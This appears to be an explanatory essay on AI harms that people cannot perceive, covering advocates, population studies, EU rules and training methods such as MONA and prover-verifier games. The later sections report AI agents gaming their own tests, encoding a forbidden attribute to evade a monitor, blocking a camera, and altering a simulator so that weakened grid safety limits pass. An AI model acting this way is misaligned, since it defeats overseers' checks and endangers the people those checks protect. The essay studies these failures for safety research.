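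GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants scored 74 per cent without the extra questions and 73 per cent with them, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer without checking. They became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them, although less so than for its right ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. One participant found nothing that disputed a wrong answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

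Experts thought that only 39 per cent of the questions GPT-4 wrote about its own wrong answers would lead a non-expert in the right direction. A current model could probably write better ones, and a full debate might have worked better than a list of questions, so the experiment is a poor guide to what the best advocates could achieve. But it suggests that an advocate would have to state its objection, not just point to where people should look.

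### Advocates that make the same mistakes

Developers could have one AI model check another instead of relying on people, but the second model may have the same blind spots. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models whose answers resemble their own, and that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

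*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the errors of people and AI models overlap on 3,957 items from tasks such as spotting deception, checking facts and judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Three people answered each item, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. A correlation of 0 would mean that one source's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 would mean that both always fail together. The correlation was 0.60 between two AI models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between people and a model.

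These correlations make a large practical difference. Suppose that two judges each get 10 per cent of cases wrong.

| Correlation between their errors | Cases both get wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.41 | 4.7% |
| 0.60 | 6.4% |

A developer who assumed that two models fail independently would expect both to be wrong in 1 case in 100. If their failures had a correlation of 0.60, both would be wrong more than six times as often. The procedure that Marro and colleagues used to settle critiques has a related weakness. A panel of AI models votes on each critique, and people see it only if the models disagree, so people would not catch a mistake that every model shares.

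The lower correlation with people is a good reason to keep them involved. People were slightly less accurate than Sonnet overall, at 62.5 per cent compared with 65.3, but they were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of the items. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78 per cent. Shi and colleagues chose tasks that were difficult for models, so the gain would be smaller where AI is nearly always right.

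Nobody yet knows how to obtain most of that gain. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between the human and AI answers, mostly based on each source's confidence. On average, these methods did slightly worse than using the better source alone.

AI assistance did not solve the problem either. In one condition, Sonnet gave people three possible answers with reasons, and in another, Gemini divided the task into parts and suggested answers to most of them. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided people were right 36.7 per cent of the time, compared with 20.6 per cent for those who saw its three suggestions. The corresponding figures for Gemini were 36.2 and 21.8 per cent. In one deception task, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was correct, only 11 per cent of people who picked a suggestion chose the correct one.

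The researchers caution that these comparisons do not establish that the assistance caused the drop. The pattern is still worrying for contestation. People did better on questions the model had answered correctly and worse on those it had got wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed and did not reveal that the most needed objections had been lost.

### What users notice that AI judges miss

Ordinary users also supply information that AI judges lack. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user objected to an AI model's answer. They asked two models to improve each answer, once with the objection and once without it.

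| Model revising the answer | Problem fixed without the objection | Problem fixed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, a larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, a smaller model | 26% | 53% |

They then gave both revisions to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked which was better. When only the revision based on the objection had fixed the problem, Gemini chose it 34 per cent of the time for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller one. A developer who relied on these judgements could conclude that users' objections were useless and discard them.

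The figures for real conversations are uncertain because an AI model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also ran a more controlled test by planting 2,000 errors in good answers, such as leaving out a line that stops a command from deleting every user account. An AI model wrote the objections, and this time the verdicts agreed well with human ones. Objections again helped both models, raising the larger model's success rate from 86.3 to 95.6 per cent and the smaller one's from 42.7 to 77.9 per cent.

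The larger model also judged the smaller one's revisions of the planted errors. It recognised the correct revision in 87.7 per cent of cases where it could fix the error without help, but in only 72.2 per cent of cases where it had needed the objection to fix it. A model asked to act as an advocate may therefore perform worst on the errors for which an advocate is most needed.

These results give developers a strong reason not to replace complaints with AI judges. But every real case in the study began with a user who had noticed something wrong, so the results do not show that users can supply what AI judges miss when people cannot perceive the harm.

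### Who checks the advocate?

An advocate is also an AI system that people may be unable to judge. The same is true of a third system that checks the advocate, and of a fourth that checks the third.

People can stop this regress for the objections an advocate does raise, by checking those objections themselves. The woman did not have to trust the second AI system about her will, because she read the page and saw that no clause covered the land. An objection she can check is useful even if the system that raised it is dishonest, badly trained or usually wrong.

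When the advocate finds no fault, she cannot check it in the same way, because she cannot tell whether there is no fault or the advocate missed one. A consumer organisation could measure how often it misses gaps by giving it wills in which lawyers had planted them. Suppose that 1 per cent of AI-drafted wills have a gap, and that the advocate finds 80 per cent of the gaps while wrongly objecting to 5 per cent of sound wills. When it raises no objection, the chance that a will has a gap falls from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. This is reassuring, but only about gaps like the ones the lawyers thought to plant.

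False alarms may be the larger problem. Among 10,000 wills, this advocate would find 80 of the 100 gaps and also raise 495 false objections. Clients lose little if they can check each objection in two minutes by reading a page. But if each check needs a lawyer who charges £200, checking all 575 objections would cost £115,000, or about £1,440 per confirmed gap. Many clients would start to ignore the advocate.

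Someone also has to decide what goals the advocate should have. A company that sells wills and also supplies the advocate has a reason to keep objections rare. An advocate whose training rewards the client's approval may learn to raise objections she likes to hear, or to make her rely on it. Using a different developer's model makes the advocate more independent, though Goel and colleagues found that models from different developers can still make similar mistakes.

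### When an advocate makes a harm contestable

An AI advocate can turn an imperceptible harm into one that a person can contest if six conditions hold:

1. The advocate has the information that reveals the error. This may be the person's file, the system's records or the options she never saw.
2. It does not share the mistake that caused the error.
3. It can reduce its objection to claims that she, or a person she trusts, can check with the time and knowledge available.
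4. It objects early enough for her to act, and raises few enough false alarms that she still listens.
5. It serves her interests and not those of the company whose system it is checking.
6. Someone with the authority to change the decision has to consider her objection.

If the advocate has the information but cannot give her a claim to check, she has to choose between two systems she does not understand. If the advocate has a good record, she may still be right to believe it, but she is trusting it rather than contesting the decision on grounds of her own.

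The five invented cases of imperceptible harm would come out very differently.

| Person | What an advocate could tell her or him | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Woman with the will | No clause covers property bought later | The advocate has to read the will before she dies |
| Nurse | The platform ranked her low because of a three-year break | The platform would have to disclose its rankings |
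| Chatbot user | His evening conversations now last over two and a half hours | He may not think that this is bad |
| Heart attack patient | Another painkiller carries a lower risk | It cannot tell whether the drug caused her own heart attack |
| Student | Outside examiners find her essays unoriginal | She judges the objection by the standard her tutor taught her |

The woman with the will gains the most because she only needs someone to point out the gap. The nurse knows about her own career break, so she could also check what an advocate told her, but even a highly intelligent advocate couldn't report a ranking it has no access to. A law that gave the nurse access to the ranking might help her more than a better model would.

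The student is the hardest to help. She could read the examiners' comments and conclude that the examiners do not appreciate clear writing. An AI advocate might eventually persuade her otherwise, but it would be teaching her a standard, as the tutor did, and she could reasonably ask why she should prefer the new one.

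## Can studies of whole populations find harms that individuals miss?

The heart attack patient could not tell from her own case whether the painkiller was to blame, but researchers can find out whether a drug does harm by comparing groups of patients. Such comparisons have exposed serious harms that no victim could have reported. However, they often require very large numbers of people, and the harm continues until somebody with enough power acts on the result.

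### One stroke in six

Suppose an AI system that manages people's medicines raises their yearly risk of a stroke from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent. Among 100,000 users, 1,200 will have a stroke in a year instead of 1,000. If the system never prevents a stroke, it caused 200 of the 1,200, or one in six, and if it does prevent some, it caused more. None of the 1,200 can tell whether the system caused their stroke. Their doctors can't either, since a doctor with 500 patients on the system would expect six strokes a year instead of five.

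To detect the rise, researchers could assign people at random to use the system or not, and count strokes for a year. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two risks. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent of trials in which the system has no effect, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of this size. With p₁ = 0.010 and p₂ = 0.012, the term in square brackets is 0.02176 and the squared difference is 0.000004, so n is about 43,000.

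With about 43,000 people per group, researchers would expect about 430 strokes in one group and 516 in the other. Chance typically makes the two counts differ by about 30, so researchers would probably detect a gap of 86. With 5,000 people per group, they would expect 50 and 60 strokes, and would miss the harm 84 per cent of the time.

| Yearly risk without the system | Yearly risk with it | People needed per group |
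|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2.0% | 2,300 |
| 1.0% | 1.2% | 43,000 |
| 1.0% | 1.1% | 163,000 |
| 0.04% | 0.05% | 706,000 |

The last row is the hypothetical painkiller that raised heart attacks from 400 to 500 per million people. A medical trial as large as that row requires would be very expensive. A company with 50 million users could split them between two versions of its software fairly cheaply, and many companies already do this to compare sales. But its records would not show strokes or heart attacks, so it would also need medical data.

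### How long it took to withdraw Vioxx

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Its maker, Merck, sold it mainly to people with arthritis, as a drug gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. More than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004.

Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so when a patient taking the arthritis drug Vioxx had one, the doctor had little reason to suspect the drug. The evidence of harm came from trials that Merck was running for other purposes. Doctors were better placed to notice the harm from thalidomide, a sedative that caused limb defects in babies, because those defects were otherwise very rare.

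Merck had set up the first of these, known as VIGOR, to show that Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than an older drug, naproxen. By March 2000 the company knew that patients on Vioxx had had more heart attacks. Bombardier and colleagues (2000) reported 17 heart attacks among about 4,000 patients on Vioxx and 4 among about 4,000 on naproxen, and the journal's editors later learned of three more in the Vioxx group. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out, but to explain the difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

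The FDA could not order Merck to change the label on Vioxx, so it had to negotiate, and a warning appeared only in April 2002. The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial testing whether Vioxx prevents growths in the bowel. Bresalier and colleagues (2005) reported that 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on a placebo. A trial of this size was enough to detect the harm because Vioxx nearly doubled the risk and the trial followed patients for up to three years.

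Merck withdrew Vioxx four and a half years after the first trial results, and much of that delay was avoidable. Jüni and colleagues (2004) pooled the trials and concluded that the extra heart attacks had been statistically clear by the end of 2000. Graham and colleagues (2005) used the records of 1.4 million patients of an American health insurer to estimate that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

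### Adverts that people never saw

The nurse whom a recruitment platform ranked too low never learned about the job she missed. A woman who sees no advert for a well-paid job likewise cannot know that the website showed it to men. Auditors can find out by creating simulated users and comparing the adverts they see, or by buying adverts and checking who is shown them.

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) wrote a program that posed as people browsing the web, some with their gender set to male and some to female. Google showed adverts for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000 to the male profiles 1,852 times and to the female profiles 318 times. The researchers could not tell whether Google's system, the advertiser or competing advertisers had caused the gap.

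Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) ruled out one of these explanations by buying the adverts on Facebook themselves and targeting the same audience with each. Facebook showed their adverts for lumber jobs to an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white, and those for supermarket cashiers to one that was 85 per cent female. Facebook did not report users' race, so the researchers used North Carolina's public voter records to target black voters in some areas and white voters in others, then inferred race from where Facebook showed each advert. They also tried images so transparent that people saw only a blank square. The audiences still differed depending on the hidden image, so software must have been reading the images and choosing viewers before anyone could react to them.

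Job ads might reach different audiences because those audiences have different qualifications. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) therefore paired ads for jobs that needed the same skills, such as delivering for Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and for Instacart, whose drivers are mostly women. The paired ads' audiences still differed by gender on Facebook, but not on LinkedIn.

These audits could not identify a single woman who would have applied for a lumber job and got it. The American government could act without identifying such an individual. It sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over housing adverts and settled in June 2022. Meta agreed to build a system that compares the people who have seen a housing advert with everyone the advertiser wanted to reach and corrects the difference, without any user having to notice it. By the end of 2023, the gap by sex had to be no more than 10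 per cent for 91.7 per cent of these adverts, and the gap by estimated race had to be that small for 81.0 per cent.

### An AI tutor that may have lowered grades

The University of Maryland wanted to know the effect of its own AI tutor before offering it to all 40,000 students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). In autumn 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the tutor to their courses, which had 2,379 students in all (Liu, Sweet et al., 2026, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*).

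Among classes taking the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of her class to below about 64 per cent of it. Recorded participation in online quizzes, discussions and assignments fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Across all the courses, Liu and colleagues estimated a smaller and less certain drop in grades of 0.29 standard deviations. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students.

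Low use gives serious reason to doubt that the tutor itself lowered grades. Only about 15 per cent of students with access ever used it, and about 40 per cent of those used it for a single session. Bartanen (2026) argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that so little use should have had almost no effect. If the tutor affected only the students who used it, it must have lowered their grades by an average of about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to move a typical student to the bottom 1 per cent of the class. Instructors might have taught differently once their courses had a tutor, or its presence might have encouraged students to use other AI tools, but the trial did not establish either.

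Chance is another possibility, because the trial randomised only 30 instructors. An instructor's teaching and grading habits affect the grades of all their students. If a tenth of the variation in grades came from differences between instructors, 2,379 students would provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. A simple comparison of that size could reliably detect only effects of about a third of a standard deviation or more. Matching similar courses helps, but small studies that find an effect still tend to overestimate it.

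*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university has held off on a wider release. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and one of the study's co-authors, said the study had produced no clear findings. Holding off seems a sensible response to weak evidence of a large harm. It also shows how a study can influence a decision before any student complains.

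The result does not apply to AI tutors in general. Only two of the Maryland instructors finished the term with the tutor set to guide students towards an answer rather than give it. In *One Click Away*, a trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, pupils used a coaching tutor alongside ordinary practice exercises, and their mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports gains when instructors designed AI tools for problems in their own classes, but the trial was too small to show which designs worked best.

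### Who objects when no victim can?

A population study can show that a system harmed a group without showing which members it harmed. This is a problem for anyone who wants to sue, because in most civil cases a claimant must show that the defendant more likely than not caused her injury. A stroke patient with a one-in-six chance of having been harmed would lose. Even the patients who took Vioxx in APPROVe would have struggled, because the drug multiplied their risk of a heart attack or stroke by about 1.92, so the chance that it caused any one patient's heart attack or stroke was about 48 per cent (0.92 ÷ 1.92).

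Merck won most of the Vioxx cases that went to trial, but it faced tens of thousands of claims and agreed in November 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle them. To qualify, claimants had to show that they had suffered a heart attack or stroke, had received at least 30 pills and had been taking Vioxx in the two weeks before it. They did not have to prove that the drug had caused it. Some of the money went to people whom Vioxx had not harmed, because nobody could tell them apart from those it had.

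Collective action is harder when people don't know they belong to a group. Hakkarainen (2021), in *Naming something collective does not make it so*, points out that algorithms sort people by combinations of features that discrimination law may not recognise as a group. In one Finnish case, a tribunal found that a lender had unlawfully refused a man credit because of a combination of his gender, age, place of residence and other features. Finnish-speaking men in a certain kind of area have no association to represent them.

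Groups of workers sometimes find harms that individuals miss. Italian unions sued the food delivery company Deliveroo over an algorithm that gave the best shifts to the riders it ranked most reliable. In December 2020 a court in Bologna held that the ranking was discriminatory because it ignored riders' reasons for not working. The unions could compare the experiences of many riders, which no single rider could do.

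In *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Perry Keller and Archie Drake support public interest groups bringing such cases but describe several obstacles. Litigation takes money and expertise, and courts usually want proof of harm to specific people. Harms that are small for each person or vary between people, but are large for society, are therefore especially hard to litigate. In the EU, approved consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many consumers at once, and the AI Act extends this to breaches of its own rules.

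Groups also need evidence, and companies hold most of it. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political adverts from volunteers' browsers. Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let researchers approved by a regulator request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. That right does not cover an AI system just because many people use it. A hospital's diagnostic software or a welfare agency's benefits model would fall outside it.

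### Which European duties are in force?

The EU AI Act would assign some of this work to the companies that supply "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, public benefits and medical devices. *Article 72* (2024) requires them to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime. *Article 73* requires them to report serious incidents that the system directly or indirectly caused, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights.

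Both articles formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but as of December 2026 almost nobody has to follow them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, and without those rules the two duties cover no systems. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, therefore gives the later dates for incident reporting.

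| Who has the duty | When it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models (incident reports only) | Already in force, since 2 August 2025 |
| Suppliers of new high-risk systems for uses such as hiring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Suppliers of new high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Suppliers of high-risk systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 |
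| Suppliers of other high-risk systems already on the market | Only after a significant change to the design |

A welfare agency that already uses the benefits model could therefore wait until August 2030 to comply. The platform that ranked the nurse low might never have to comply if its design stays the same. The delay is partly because technical standards are late. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

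Even after these duties take effect, they may miss the kind of harm that population studies are good at finding. The European Commission hopes that incident reports will "detect risks early", but a supplier has to report an incident only once it finds a causal link to its system or a reasonable likelihood of one. In the invented example, the chance that the system caused any single stroke is one in six, so a supplier that looked at strokes one at a time might report none of the 1,200.

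Continuous monitoring is better suited to this, because a supplier could count strokes across all its users. But Article 72 does not expressly require the supplier to compare its users with non-users, and without that comparison 1,200 strokes might look normal. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, and could use that guidance to recommend comparison groups.

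A change in the new regulation should help auditors by letting companies use sensitive data, such as race or health, to detect and correct bias if other data is not enough and they follow strict safeguards. A company could then measure directly what Ali and colleagues had to infer from voter records.

### Someone has to choose what to measure

VIGOR and APPROVe revealed the danger of Vioxx only because their staff recorded heart attacks as well as stomach problems and bowel growths. Researchers studying an AI system may not know which harm to look for. One example is the student whose tutor taught her to prefer fluent summaries to original arguments. A trial that measured grades might find that the tutor helped her, especially if her examiners also liked fluent summaries.

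Measuring more outcomes also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a system has no effect and researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, they have a 64 per cent chance of at least one. They can lower that chance by applying a stricter test to each outcome, but the trial of the medicine system would then need about 81,000 people per group instead of 43,000.

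Averages can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose the medicine system raises the yearly risk of a stroke from 1.0 to 2.0 per cent for a tenth of its users, such as people with a certain kidney disease, and lowers it to 0.9 per cent for everyone else. The average risk is then 1.01 per cent, almost unchanged. Researchers would find the harm only if they analysed those patients' results separately and had enough of them in the trial.

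### When everyone uses AI

A comparison also needs people the system has not affected, and they are becoming harder to find. Students in the Maryland classes without the tutor could still use ChatGPT. If half the effect of the medicine system also reached the comparison group, through similar products or doctors who had adopted its practices, the trial would be comparing a risk of 1.2 per cent with one of 1.1 per cent and would need about 178,000 people in each group.

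Researchers can compare people who choose to use a system with people who do not, but the two groups usually differ in other ways. Barshay describes a study of Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor, among 6,000 pupils in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The tutor may have helped them, or they may have been more motivated. A developer could avoid this problem by releasing a system to randomly chosen groups at different times and comparing those who have it with those still waiting.

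Waiting for results is a problem when products change quickly. In the APPROVe trial, the extra risk from Vioxx became apparent only after 18 months. The Maryland tutor ran on GPT-4o, which was more than two years old when the results appeared. If a developer replaces its model every few months, a three-year trial will have tested a product nobody uses anymore, though its successors may share the same fault.

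Some effects appear only when a whole society adopts a technology. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 job interviews, and a trial assigns a random half of them to write their applications with an AI system. If the users get 60 interviews and the non-users get 40, the trial will show that the system raises a person's chance of an interview from 8 to 12 per cent. If all 1,000 use it, there are still only 100 interviews, so everyone's chance is 10 per cent. The trial correctly measured the advantage over non-users, but that advantage disappears when everyone uses the system.

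The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear would be an effect of this kind. A trial could test whether an assistant makes individual users less willing to decide things for themselves, but it could not randomly assign half of humanity to an economy without AI. Researchers could compare countries that adopt AI at different speeds, as economists do to study the effects of oil wealth. But there are only about 200 countries, and they trade with one another, copy one another's policies and often use the same companies' models. If lost influence is hard to regain, clear evidence from the countries that adopted AI first could also come too late to help them.

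## Should AI act only where people can judge the result?

Complaints and population studies usually correct an error only after it has hurt somebody. The alternative is to prevent imperceptible harm by confining AI systems to work that people can judge. Developers could do this in training by rewarding a system only for plans that people understand or answers they can check. Once a system is in use, companies and governments could also limit how widely and how irreversibly it acts. These restrictions would prevent some hidden errors but also some of the benefits of AI.

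### Rewarding plans that people understand

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to choose actions that earn more of it. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. An agent may do this in a single step, such as by flattering a user, or through several steps that work only in combination. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to prevent multi-step reward hacking even if nobody can detect it.

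Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn a harmless-looking first step whose only use is to make a later trick possible. MONA removes that credit:

1. The agent takes one step, such as writing tests for a computer program.
2. An overseer estimates how useful the step will be later on, without seeing what it actually leads to.
3. The agent's reward for the step is the immediate reward plus this approval.
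4. Training makes the agent better at earning the reward for that step alone. Rewards from later steps don't count.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that thorough tests and trivial tests both earn a reward of 0.8 because both are correct. The agent then writes the program and can expect to earn 1.0 if the tests are trivial but only 0.5 if they are thorough. Ordinary training adds the rewards from both steps, which favours trivial tests by 1.8 to 1.3. Under MONA, only the 0.8 counts when the agent chooses its tests, so it has no reason to prefer trivial ones, and it will favour thorough tests if the overseer values them even slightly more.

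The same change would remove the incentive that the adviser in Oberman's model had to make people reliant on it.

### How MONA did in three tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three simple settings, using the same feedback for both.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. The model got feedback on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which even a useless program could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

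In the second, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers had invented data in which nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to convey it through tone. When two applications differed only in nationality, it described the Welsh applicant's finances favourably and warned that the English applicant's needed "careful consideration". A rejected applicant who read her summary would have found no mention of her nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on the form did not affect its performance.

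The third setting was a game on a small grid where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and score twice. Using the original project's data, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that an ordinary agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and a MONA agent never did.

In one version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used the copy's score as the approval. The model being trained went back to encoding nationality, because this led the copy to better-scoring decisions. Approval therefore has to depend on what the overseer expects, not on how well the decision turns out.

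The game's overseer also had perfect foresight, which no real overseer has. Heath replaced it with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under the perfect overseer. These were pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps, while the original work used about a million. The result does not show that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at its task has little opportunity to cheat.

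### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will usually earn less reward than ordinary training. Their example is "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took this brilliant move for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. MONA agents could still outperform people, because it is often easier to recognize a good plan than to think of one.

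MONA also doesn't prevent harm that takes only one step. A chatbot can do harm in a single reply, for example by telling a man he owes his sister no apology. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for people to evaluate, but admit that nobody knows how small that would be for a system far more capable than people. They advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, which they thought were too weak to justify its drawbacks. Those systems were much less capable than the ones of late 2026.

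### Training AI to write answers people can check

A less restrictive approach lets an AI system find answers in its own way but trains it to present them so that people can check them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call this ease of checking legibility. They first trained a model solely to get school mathematics problems right. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

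The researchers then used a "prover-verifier game", in which a large model (the prover) writes solutions and a much smaller model (the verifier) judges them.

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. As a helpful prover, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As a sneaky prover, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
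3. The verifier trains again on a mixture that includes the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work. Writing for a small model therefore also made solutions clearer to people. But Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover solved only about 60 per cent of the problems, while the model trained purely for correctness solved about 80 per cent.

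Kim and Lee tried to avoid this "legibility tax" by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution to make it easier to check without changing the answer. In their experiment, which used weaker models, accuracy was 57.0 per cent without the translator and 56.9 per cent with it. A single model trained in roughly the older way reached 22.3 per cent. They did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

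All of this training used problems with known answers. It would be harder to apply to fuzzy tasks, because they have no answer key to show which of the sneaky prover's solutions are wrong.

Developers can also try to make what a system has learned easier for people to read. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) left a model unchanged and had a second AI model repeatedly rewrite its instructions, keeping versions that earned more reward. One test rewarded the model for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI, but for answering sceptical users sensibly. Instructions that produced this behaviour often described the strategy in plain English, while models that learned it through reinforcement learning mentioned it much less often in their written reasoning. Deleting the harmful instructions reduced the behaviour, but the researchers had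 told the AI model that deleted them what to look for, so somebody still had to recognise the strategy as harmful.

### Why a fixed objective gets more dangerous

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that AI capability itself may need to be limited. The paper considers objectives that score only outcomes and that designers fix before the system learns about its environment.

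In one of their examples, an AI agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. It is scored on how few power cuts occur and whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. For a while, customers would notice only a more reliable supply, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout would have grown. A less competent agent could not have done this. The designers can forbid this trick once they know about it, but they cannot list every other trick in advance.

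The formal argument compares two baselines. An agent that knows nothing about the world or about people's wishes is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. A very capable agent with an objective unrelated to people's wishes would rearrange the world in ways that destroy most of what they value. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between these two. To stay above the threshold, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

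(1 ÷ p) × [v × log₂(v ÷ b) + (1 − v) × log₂((1 − v) ÷ (1 − b))]

Here v is the threshold, b is roughly the value that the capable agent with the unrelated objective would produce, and p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If p is tiny, any single good outcome that designers describe will probably be impossible, so they have to describe enough good outcomes that at least one is likely to be possible.

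With v = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the term in square brackets is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A person who chooses the better of two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so at ten seconds per choice, supplying them all would take over 3,000 years of full-time work. Marklund and colleagues think the objective for a coding agent could need far more bits, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes.

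This bound assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences are more regular, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes share a value, but learning the value of one group of outcomes still reveals nothing about the other groups. Nobody has measured p for a real system. The theorem therefore explains how a competent AI with an imperfect objective could cause a catastrophe, but not how likely that is.

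A second theorem, called "Goldilocks' Law", is more hopeful. However little information designers can supply, some objective will do better than the harmless baseline if there is a suitable limit on how hard the system pursues it. In practice, developers can impose such a limit by stopping training early or by keeping the system's behaviour close to that of an earlier model. But the theorem does not specify where to set the limit. In the recommendation website example, the designers' measurements kept rising even after the site had begun to get worse.

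Designers could instead keep updating the objective, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but Marklund and colleagues leave open when this would prevent catastrophe.

### Staged release, reversible actions and limits on volume

Developers and regulators can also restrict how people use a system after training. In a staged release, a few people use it first, and more get access only if nothing goes wrong. With the AI system for managing medicines that raised the risk of a stroke, a randomised trial large enough to expose the harm would cause about 86 extra strokes in a year. If five million people started using the system at once, it would cause about 10,000. A staged release helps only if someone measures the right outcome and waits long enough.

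Developers can apply the same idea to training. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied how models from smaller runs behaved.

Another precaution is to allow only actions that people can undo. An agent that works on someone's computer might be allowed to move files to a recycle bin but not to delete them for good. Farquhar and colleagues think such limits are sensible, but point out that the limits work only if people know which actions are dangerous and the system has few other ways to achieve the same result. For example, an agent that can't delete a file could still destroy it by replacing its contents with blank text.

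Limits on volume protect the time people have for checking. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, describes the problem with the inequality V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review, L is the time each one takes, and C is the reviewers' total time. For example, a patent office with 1,500 hours of examiners' time a month can properly examine 100 applications that need 15 hours each. If AI helps inventors file 300 a month, the office must either skip 200 or spend only five hours on each application.

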